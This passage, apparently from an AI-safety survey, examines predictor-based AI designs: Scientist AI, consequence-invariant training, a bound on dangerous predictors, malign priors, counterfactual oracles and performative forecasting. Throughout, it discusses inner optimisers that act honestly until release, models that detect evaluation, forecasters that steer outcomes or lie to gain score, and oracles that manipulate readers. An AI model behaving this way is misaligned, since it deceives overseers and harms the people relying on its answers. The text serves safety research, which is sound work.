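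*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements may appear in the data as plain fact. Everything else takes the form "someone claimed X", with a source and a date. The truth of X becomes a hidden variable, which the system has to include among the possible causes when it explains why someone claimed X. Facts should make good explanations, because a single fact can account for many claims. If a chemical is toxic, its toxicity helps explain the lab report, the warning label and the complaints from factory workers.

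Users can then ask about X itself. They could also ask what a given source would write next, and Bengio and colleagues show that a language model's next-token probabilities can in principle be recovered from the answers. But the system would treat "what would the tabloid print?" and "have they split up?" as separate questions. All this depends on contextualisation, a conversion of human text that nobody has yet fully worked out. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but leave the algorithm for later.

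A forecaster that only returns probabilities can't produce hypotheses, so the design adds a generator that proposes them, along with arguments and possible causes. The estimator then assigns each one a probability. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator checks them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

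### Training that ignores consequences

Separating facts from claims would achieve little if developers then rewarded the system for what its answers led to. Answers that steered people towards the rewarded results would score well, even if they were false.

Consequence-invariant training removes that signal. It may penalise a predictor for disagreeing with the posterior, but never for what happens after someone acts on its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as less obvious channels, such as keeping whichever saved version of the network made the fewest errors after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers, because training it to forecast a consequence does not reward it for causing that consequence. Researchers may later record what followed from its answers and add those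 records to the data for a new training run. That leaves open part of the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a model's outputs shape its successors' training data. Within a single run, however, influencing the world does not improve a predictor's score.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. Suppose that a fair coin toss next year will decide whether Ann or Bob gets a prize. Swapping heads with tails, along with everything that follows from each, leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same under every swap of this kind, so it has to give Ann and Bob the same chance. They prove that the exact posterior meets this condition. A half-trained network almost certainly won't, because its errors won't be symmetric, so they require the training process to be symmetric instead. They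 admit that this is hard to verify from outside. The definition doesn't constrain predictions about outcomes that the past already settles, and if the prior is biased towards some outcomes, a consequence-invariant predictor can be too.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

An ideal posterior may be harmless, but training might produce a dangerous predictor before reaching it. The main theorem in the 2026 safety paper is about this risk. The designers choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. For each answer, a guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, even with the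 guardrail in place. Such a predictor has to underestimate harm, usually on many questions.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far each predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. This bound holds within each band, so it also holds for the average over bands.

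The difficult part is showing that the factors are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

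They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in 10,000 treats flattery as harmless, for example, that predictor might make all the necessary mistakes at once, and the fraction would then be closer to 10⁻⁴. They concede in the paper's appendix that such predictors can be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

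A commenter in the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gave an example that shows how much depends on R_shell. The example was drawing a network's weights at random until a draw has a low loss, a method that nobody considers safer than ordinary training. This method has a C_bad of 1, so by the theorem the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most R_shell. Anyone who would be nervous about a network found this way therefore doubts that R_shell is small.

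Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. It could favour them only if they happened to share some feature that affects how training proceeds. This seems plausible, but the theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

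Nobody can compute either factor directly. The paper proposes searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether gradients, or other quantities that influence training, predict which networks are dangerous. If they do, C_bad could be large.

The theorem also depends on how "dangerous" is defined. It uses the posterior, not the real world, to determine how likely a predictor is to cause H, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. The exact posterior is a safe target only if it stays within the limit behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this, since many small risks can add up. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions,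 not an absolute guarantee. The result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of any agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

### When a classifier becomes a chess player

In the same forum discussion, Raymond Douglas objected that the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. The proposal had contrasted a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained by log loss, which is not. Douglas replied that he could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. He argued that it becomes a player because people label its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", though the network is the same either way. In his view, the fact that a system can be seen as merely predicting doesn't tell us much.

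A reply in the discussion gives a way to tell the two apart. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. What such an agent puts out therefore has to depend on how people will respond. An oracle, meaning a system that only answers questions, selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone does with them. (The reply sets aside self-fulfilling prophecies.)

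Suppose the owner of Douglas's chess classifier always plays the move with the second-highest rating. A system that was trying to win would rate the best move second. The classifier would still rate the best move highest, and so lose games it could have won. An owner who wanted to lose to a child could use the same ratings and always play the lowest-rated move. The classifier contains information about how to win, but the goal of winning comes from the rule for using the ratings.

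Douglas is still right about the combined system. A classifier plus the rule "play the top-rated move" steers towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, so on the behavioural reading it has a goal. Another participant noted that many people would use an oracle this way, by asking what code to put into a robot and then installing it. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor isn't. They want any agency to be in separate code that people can inspect.

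The discussion also contains a more gradual version of the case for predictors, which ranks training methods by how much reason they give to expect an agent. Training a system on a company's stock price ranks highest, because years of rapid actions and observations lie behind each result. Training today's chatbots by reinforcement learning ranks much lower, and scoring each answer directly, without regard to its effects, ranks lowest. A third participant added that agency is useful, so a system without it may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, and that the extra computing power might bring some agency back.

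The reply about truth holds only if developers have built the oracle to specification. The approach could still fail if the posterior is a bad target or if the trained network doesn't closely match it.

### Agents inside the prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even perfect Bayesian prediction could serve some agent's purposes. He was discussing the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior. Under this prior, every computer program that could have produced the data is a hypothesis, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related prior, which favours causal models with short descriptions.

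Some short programs simulate universes. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a forum essay on the argument, a universe with simple laws takes very few bits to specify. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of them and work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior. They could then make their universe output exactly the data that such a predictor sees, until an important decision depended on a forecast. At that point they would output something false that served their interests.

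How much this matters depends on the weight those programs have. Suppose the ordinary hypotheses give an action a 20% chance of causing a disaster, while the programs with scheming beings give it zero. If those programs have 1% of the weight, the posterior probability of disaster is 19.8%, and the error is harmless. If they have 99%, it is 0.2%, and a guardrail might let the action through. The posterior would still have no preferences, since it is only a weighted average, but its answers would serve the preferences of the beings in those programs.

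Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that these programs would have very little weight. In Christiano's account, the beings pick an important and exploitable world at random, which happens to be ours, and broadcast data from it. A simpler hypothesis would leave out the beings and draw the data directly from the same collection of worlds. If including the beings takes 20 more bits, their version starts with about a millionth of the simpler version's weight. Both versions fit the data equally well until the false forecast, so the evidence never raises that fraction. Christiano had suggested that the version with the beings could need fewer bits because it is complicated to specify where in the world the data come from. But the beings have to find the right location too, so both versions need the bits that specify it. Cohen and Hutter add that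 if the hypothesis with the beings were the simpler one, we ought to believe that something similar is producing our own experience.

Their reply works only if the collection of worlds has a short description that doesn't mention the beings. In Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), one passage describes the beings' procedure. They would sample civilisations, find the predictions for which those civilisations use the universal prior, and favour the ones most worth corrupting. A program that simulates the beings gets the result of this reasoning without having to spell it out. The dispute is therefore about which is shorter, a universe that happens to produce such beings or a direct description of what they would choose. Nobody has written out either one. Cohen and Hutter have the better of the argument about location, but this question remains open.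 (Christiano himself, they report, thinks only that his argument might be correct for the AI systems people will actually build.)

Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself, just as a criminologist can understand burglars. If such a model came to dominate, they expect that questions about its explanations would reveal it. They also expect it to raise the system's estimates of harm, which would make the guardrail stricter. This works less well for Christiano's beings than for an agent whose crimes show up in the model's predictions, because the beings control what the model predicts and could have it forecast that nothing bad will happen. The safety theorem wouldn't protect against them either, because it takes its estimates of harm from the same posterior. The paper handles this by assuming a neutral prior, and that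 assumption has to rule out Christiano's scenario.

### The network that approximates the posterior

No one can compute the exact posterior over everything that people might ask, so a real Scientist AI would be a neural network that approximates it. Douglas also objected that several models of the world may fit the same data, and that a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. That choice doesn't arise with the exact posterior, which averages over all the theories that fit the data, weighting each by its posterior probability. But a network that only approximates this average can favor one theory over another, and which one it favors depends on how training shaped it.

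*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that training might produce a network containing an optimiser whose goal differs from the training objective. If this optimiser understood that training would alter it whenever it performed badly, it could perform well until release and pursue its own goal afterwards. The network's training loss would look just like an honest predictor's.

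Cohen and Hutter argue against this and five other routes from imitation to catastrophe. Their subject is imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a person would do. That is closer to next-token prediction than to Scientist AI, but their main points apply to any training that scores predictions and ignores their effects. (Cohen is also an author of the 2025 and 2026 Scientist AI papers that Bengio led, which treat imitation as a danger because a system might pick up human drives such as self-preservation. His argument with Hutter is only that imitation probably won't lead to extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of one.)

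One of the six arguments, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns the goal of predicting well. He argues that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention, and that whatever makes those decisions is aiming at accuracy. Because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, this part of the system would try to take over the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that, in all its experience, this part's choices have affected only the computation around it. A model in which its choices have no other effects fits that experience perfectly. Adding effects on the outside world would not improve the fit and would make the model more complicated, because it would have to specify what each possible choice does on Earth. A sensible learner would use the simpler model, and would then have no reason to try to control anything outside the computation.

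Yudkowsky later argued that a system able to simulate a person making plans must contain something that can plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner must be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. To predict someone ordering computer parts by email, the system would give its planner that person's goal and, as the available actions, the keys on that person's keyboard. The system would then output a prediction of which keys the person will press, and nothing in it would send the emails.

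They make two main points against Hubinger and colleagues. First, the inner agent needs to believe that it exists in a world that continues after the next adjustment to its weights. Nothing in the task requires this belief, because each prediction is over before the adjustment happens. Second, the agent couldn't protect itself. During training, the part of the network that predicts human behaviour does all the useful computation, and the agent only approves the result. They write that a rock could do that as well. The agent's weights don't improve the predictions, so further training should wear them away or put them to better use.

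Neither point is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which language models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, so beliefs about being in training seem possible. But those models had usually been trained with reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter also consider dangerous. The second point depends on how the network is built. If the same weights both run the agent and predict human behaviour, training can't simply discard them. Cohen and Hutter think training would still gradually reduce how much those weights serve the agent, but they say their argument for this isn't conclusive.

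For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on making the system explain its answers. The generator has to give reasons in ordinary language, and the estimator assigns each reason a probability that feeds into the final answer. An inner agent would have to reveal itself in those reasons or keep giving answers that they don't support. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a network represents may never be put into words, so this is only a partial solution.

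Training loss gives little further protection. Consider a predictor that matches the posterior on every question except one in a million, where it assigns a probability of 1% and the posterior probability is 50%. Its average log loss would be only 0.0000016 nats higher than the posterior's. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about safety, which would increase the loss from many such errors, but an agent that could recognise the important cases might still err on only a handful of them. The argument that training won't produce such a predictor therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad, not on how closely the network matches the posterior on average.

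## Forecasts that change the outcome they forecast

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and forecasts of share prices, elections and bank runs often do. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch it. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the traffic gets heavier.

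Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020. They called it performative prediction, meaning a forecast whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts. Sometimes people want a forecast because it helps them change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions disease forecasts, which doctors want so that they can prevent the disease.

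### Self-consistent forecasts

A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once people have read the forecast p. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. The graph of f runs from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where f(p) = p.

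Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.10 if the published forecast is below 0.5, because depositors stay calm, and with probability 0.99 otherwise, because they rush to withdraw their money. This f jumps at 0.5, so the theorem doesn't apply. There are still two self-consistent forecasts, 0.10 and 0.99, because if a newspaper prints either one, the bank will fail with that probability.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 70% or less is too low because the patient doesn't get the extra care, and a forecast above 70% is too high because the patient does. If developers kept retraining a model on recent patients, its forecasts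 for these patients would swing back and forth across the threshold.

### What the score rewards

The bank's two self-consistent forecasts are equally honest, but the higher one scores better. Under the log score, 0.10 has an expected score of 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.325, and 0.99 has an expected score of −0.056. Choosing forecasters by their realised scores therefore favours those who cause a run by announcing one.

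A forecast scores better the more certain it makes the outcome, whether the bank fails or survives. If a reassuring forecast cut the risk of failure to 0.001, it would score −0.008 and beat the alarming one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways for a model to improve. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D, and D(θ) for the data that result from releasing θ. If the present data come from an earlier model φ, then

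Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term falls when the model fits present conditions better, which they call learning. The term in brackets falls when releasing the model shifts the data towards something easier to predict, which they call steering. Suppose newspapers have been printing a forecast of 0.10 and depositors have been calm. On the existing data, a forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 4.15, far worse than the 0.325 for a forecast of 0.10. Its loss falls to 0.056 only after its release changes how depositors behave.

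The best-scoring forecast may not be honest either. Suppose the only self-consistent forecast of some event is 80%, and each extra ten points on the forecast raise the true probability by two. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not), announcing 80% has an expected penalty of 0.160. Announcing 90% lowers the expected penalty to 0.154, although the true probability is then 82%. The exaggerated forecast is a little inaccurate, but it also makes the event more certain, which lowers the penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

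*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, including some with only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. For the intensive care patient, the best-scoring forecast is exactly a 70% chance of death. With that forecast, the patient doesn't get the extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, so the forecast scores −0.44 under the log rule. Any forecast high enough to bring extra care scores below −1.03.

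### Which forecasters would steer?

Whether a forecaster acts on this incentive depends on how developers produced it and what, if anything, it values.

Training on a fixed dataset involves no steering term. If the records come from a time when depositors were calm, training pushes the model away from 0.99, since that forecast has a loss of 4.15. If they come from a panic, the model learns to forecast 0.99, and publishing that forecast prolongs the panic. The model then has a large effect on the bank, but nothing in its training favoured that effect. Retraining on new data after each release changes little. A model that starts at 0.4 will settle at 0.10, and one that starts at 0.6 will settle at 0.99. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such resting points to echo chambers, because the data the model produces never contradict its forecasts.

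Developers who instead run many forecasters and keep those with the best scores after release will tend to keep the ones that cause bank runs. These forecasters need not understand or want their effect on depositors. Together, the developers and forecasters form a system that steers towards predictable outcomes, so the system has a goal on the behavioural reading, though no single forecaster in it needs to have one on the representational reading.

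Another kind of forecaster reasons about the effects of its forecasts but has no preference about those effects. It works out that forecasts of 0.10 and 0.99 would both prove accurate, so accuracy gives it no way to choose between them. The choice must then depend on something else, perhaps the order in which the program checks the candidates. That order may determine what happens to the bank, but it isn't evidence that the forecaster prefers either outcome.

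A forecaster that values its score would announce the run, because −0.056 is a better score than −0.325. It has a goal even on the representational reading, since it represents a high score and picks the answer that leads to one, with the bank's failure as a means to that end. But the example assumes this goal. It shows what a forecaster would do if it valued its score and understood its influence, but doesn't establish whether learning to forecast makes a system value its score.

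Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if developers never train on a prediction's effects. A model might search for answers with high expected scores. Some other pressure, such as competition between companies, might select for high scores. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly to a setting where it has influence. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradually adjusting weights.

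### From accuracy to steering

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, part of the 2019 forum series *Partial Agency*, is about a company building a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that the machine's answers will move markets and votes. Several different answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so its answer would determine which one does. This worry assumes only that the machine can foresee how people will react. The parable also compares the machine to an assassination market, in which a bet on someone's death gives the bettor a reason to cause it. That comparison also assumes that something in the machine values accuracy, or that developers select for accuracy after release.

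In the discussion that followed, one participant described a slower way this can happen, involving a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. The machine's first forecasts make the person's behavior a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make the behavior more regular still. The machine doesn't have to foresee anything for this to happen, as long as it keeps learning from data that its forecasts have affected.

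A later forum essay argues that a sufficiently general predictor will come to pursue accuracy by any available means. In its first example, a model predicts the input from a camera, and the most accurate model possible would seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever. The essay grants that developers would in practice train on fixed data, where seizing the camera is not an option. But it argues that if a predictor already tuned for accuracy gained the ability to mislead its readers or take over hardware, it would use that ability to improve its accuracy. Yudkowsky makes much the same argument about attention, and Cohen and Hutter dispute it. The essay's argument therefore works only if training on fixed data produces a forecaster that values its score.

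A commenter objected that this kind of training doesn't reward a model for influencing the data. A model that had only partly learned to scheme would sometimes wrongly conclude that it had been released and distort a forecast to gain influence. This would increase its loss, and the next training update would weaken whatever had caused the distortion. The essay's author replied that the schemer might behave like an honest predictor until it was clever enough to hide its scheming. The commenter answered that the fixed training data are equally consistent with a predictor that works perfectly until release and then displays a picture of a paperclip. Nobody had given a reason to expect the schemer in particular.

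The commenter is right that training on fixed data doesn't reward a network for influencing the outcomes it predicts. But whatever makes a network good at prediction may also tend to make it value accuracy, and the author admitted not knowing whether training tends to have this effect. Bengio and colleagues face the same uncertainty when they try to bound how often training produces dangerous predictors.

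### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke start from the worst case, a superintelligent oracle that wants reward and would manipulate its readers to get it. They propose a "counterfactual oracle", which can get reward only when nobody reads its answer. The system occasionally hides the answer from everyone, at random, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

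The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is the scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns it nothing, because it gets no reward when it has readers.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be quite wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if the public saw it. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent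 forecast, which would still be correct after publication, is 10.5.

Critics of Scientist AI have objected to the general idea of answering as if no one will read the answer. They argue that people want forecasts so that they can act on them, so a system that ignores its own effects describes a world it isn't in. For some questions, though, people need to know about that world. The unread forecast for the intensive care patient is a 90% risk of death. That number is badly wrong once the doctors have seen it and provided extra care, but it is the right one for deciding who needs that care. Someone who wants to know next week's share price, however, has little use for the price in a world without the forecast.

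The design also restricts what people can ask and do. An oracle's answer about whether a treatment works is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

Safety also depends on what the oracle cares about. A participant in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* thought the oracle must care only about doing well on the current question, because otherwise it could use the answers people do read to make later questions easier. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum essay, says this short-sightedness is probably necessary. It also says that the ideal oracle would ignore all effects of its predictions, but that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows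 how to train one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read the answers but restricts them to a short list that the designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely.

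### Changing the scoring rule

Another approach is to find a scoring rule that still rewards honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the true probability, provided there is a limit to how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, the stakes then vary enormously between questions. To keep a human expert honest, an employer might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. A model trained this way might learn very little about the low-stakes questions.

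Even this rule favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of the bank example, in which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Their rule would lead a score-maximising forecaster to report approximately the highest or the lowest of these, so the forecaster would still have a reason to prefer one future over another. They also prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was often off by more than five to ten percentage points.

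One proposal is that developers stop optimising the forecast and its effects together. During training, they would hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, and only then update the probabilities. If this process converges, it ends at or near a self-consistent forecast, and the starting point determines which one.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always achievable, however they influence the outcome, but that they are often undesirable. Suppose the forecaster in the intensive care unit randomly gives five in seven patients a forecast of exactly 70% risk of death, and the rest a forecast just above 70%. The patients given the lower figure get no extra care, and 70% of all patients die, as forecast. If every patient had received the extra care, 20% would have died.

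### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution begins by asking for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Doctors would ask how likely the patient is to die with the extra care and how likely without it, and then choose. Each forecast assumes a particular decision, so it can no longer affect the outcome by unexpectedly changing that decision.

A single forecaster that values its score still has a reason to lie. If it honestly reports a risk of 20% with the care and 90% without it, the doctors provide the care and its expected log score is −0.50. If it claims that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors withhold the care and the forecaster is scored only on its honest figure of 90%. Its expected score is then −0.33, which is better.

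Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one relative to the others, by subtracting the average of its rivals' scores from its own. An outcome that is easier to predict then helps every forecaster equally, so none gains by steering towards it. The doctors also agree to go by the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster lies about the extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the doctors provide the extra care, and the liar loses by about 1.9. If both lie, either can win by the same amount by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no forecaster gains by deviating alone) the doctors choose the better option.

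In a toy environment, training models on this competitive score made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned. The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their own scores. It doesn't cover a forecaster that wants something else, such as the hospital's closure, and could accept a lower score to get it.

### Leaving the choice to outside code

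Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an intervention in their work on Scientist AI. In the study of causes, an intervention sets a quantity from outside, whereas an observation can be used to infer what produced it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also treats the release of a predictive model as an intervention. The predictor can then answer questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if the system publishes 0.3?" Such questions avoid the complaint about describing a different world because they specify what people will read.

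Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking only questions of this kind in training, so that the predictor is never rewarded for choosing an answer for its effects. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. Most of the questions concern answers that the system will never give, so nobody will observe what would have followed. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

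Code outside the predictor then looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's probability for y in context x, and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, the code would find 0.10 and 0.99. It would choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, for example by taking the one with the lower predicted harm.

The outside code is not enough on its own, because a predictor can steer the outcome with forecasts that are accurate at every step. Bengio and colleagues consider a number that moves up or down by one at a time. If the published forecast of an upward move is between 25% and 75%, the actual chance equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor that said 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above would drive the number to 10 while always giving the correct odds.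 A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. Up and down are interchangeable in the example, so any pull towards 10 would need a matching pull towards −10. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is the same distance from both.

The outcome also depends on the rule for choosing between forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least certain forecast, regardless of its consequences. For the bank, this rule gives a 0.10 chance of failure, whereas the log score favours 0.99. But if the calm forecast would cut the risk of failure to 0.001, the rule would choose 0.99 as the less certain of the two, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

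When no self-consistent answer exists, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to publish the one that comes closest. For the intensive care patient that is 70%, the same deadly forecast that a score-maximiser would give. Their guardrail might not block this forecast, because it compares publishing an answer with withholding it, and withholding would also leave the patient without extra care. They acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis. In this case, the doctors could avoid the problem by asking for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, then deciding themselves.

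## Predictive processing: predictions that can be fulfilled by acting

A published forecast can change an outcome because people read it and react. According to predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, the brain makes many of its predictions come true more directly, by moving the body. The best-known advocates of these theories are the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed active inference, and the philosopher Andy Clark.

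### Perceiving, shivering and moving

*Radical predictive processing* (Clark, 2015) gives the example of a shape that readers take for a 13 when it follows a 12 and for a B when it follows an A, because their expectations differ. On Clark's account, higher areas of the brain continually send predictions to lower areas, which send back the errors in those predictions. The brain uses these errors to adjust its predictions until they fit the input.

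In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a neural network in this way on small patches of photographs. Each layer was trained only to predict the activity of the layer below, and the network learned to pick out edges and bars. In *Embodied Prediction*, Clark describes how some units also responded strongly to a short line and more weakly as the line got longer, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Lines in natural scenes are usually long, so the network had learned to predict long ones, and the strong response signaled an error when a line stopped early. Nothing in this process resembles wanting, because the network, like Anscombe's detective, corrects its own record and doesn't change the photographs.

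According to predictive processing, the brain weights each prediction error by its precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is (formally, one divided by the signal's variance). Clark compares this weighting to turning the volume up or down.

Suppose the brain expects a core body temperature of 37 °C and the nerves report 36 °C. If the expectation has weight w and the reading has weight v, the best estimate m is the one that minimises

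F = ½ [ v(36 − m)² + w(37 − m)² ],

which works out as the weighted average

m = (37w + 36v) / (w + v).

The estimate is 36.9 with weights of 9 to 1 in favour of the expectation, and 36.1 with weights of 1 to 9. F is 0.45 in both cases, because changing the estimate reduces one error only by increasing the other. Shivering changes the reading. If it brings the reading up to 37, both errors disappear and F falls to zero.

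F would also fall to zero if the brain expected 36 instead of 37. A forecaster would revise the expectation this way, but a person whose brain did so in a snowdrift would die. The body instead holds the expectation at 37 and burns energy until the reading matches it, so the expectation works as a set point, like the number on a thermostat's dial.

Fever shows that such an expectation has little in common with a forecast. An infection can raise the body's set point to 39 °C, and a person at a normal 37 °C then feels cold and shivers. A temperature of 39 °C becomes likely because the body is now working towards it, even though there was no earlier evidence that it was the more likely temperature.

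In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) call the expectation of a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C a "first prior". They take the term from Micah Allen and Manos Tsakiris, who use it for expectations about the bodily conditions a person needs to stay alive. The brain automatically gives high precision to any departure from a first prior, so correcting the departure takes priority over other things the person might do.

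Active inference explains movement in the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. Because the arm is still down, the prediction is wrong, and spinal reflexes contract the muscles until the error is gone. According to *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016), action can reduce error only by changing sensory signals. The prediction thus replaces the command that the brain sends to the muscles in older theories, and Clark calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy.

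The theory's vocabulary makes it easy to lose track of which expectations are forecasts and which are set points. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) uses "prior preferences" and "prior predictions or expectations" for the same thing within one sentence. The quantity that the brain is supposed to minimise, called free energy, has the same ambiguity. (In simple cases free energy is a weighted sum of squared errors, like F.)

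*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes minimising free energy with preferences from minimising it without them. In a common laboratory task, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and judges which way they are drifting. A scientist modelling this task can reasonably assume that the person doesn't care about the direction, and free energy is then lowest when the person's model fits the dots. If the scientist adds preferences, the minimum moves, and the best actions depend partly on which sensations the person prefers. The fact that a creature minimises free energy is therefore not enough to establish whether it has preferences.

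### Correlation or inference?

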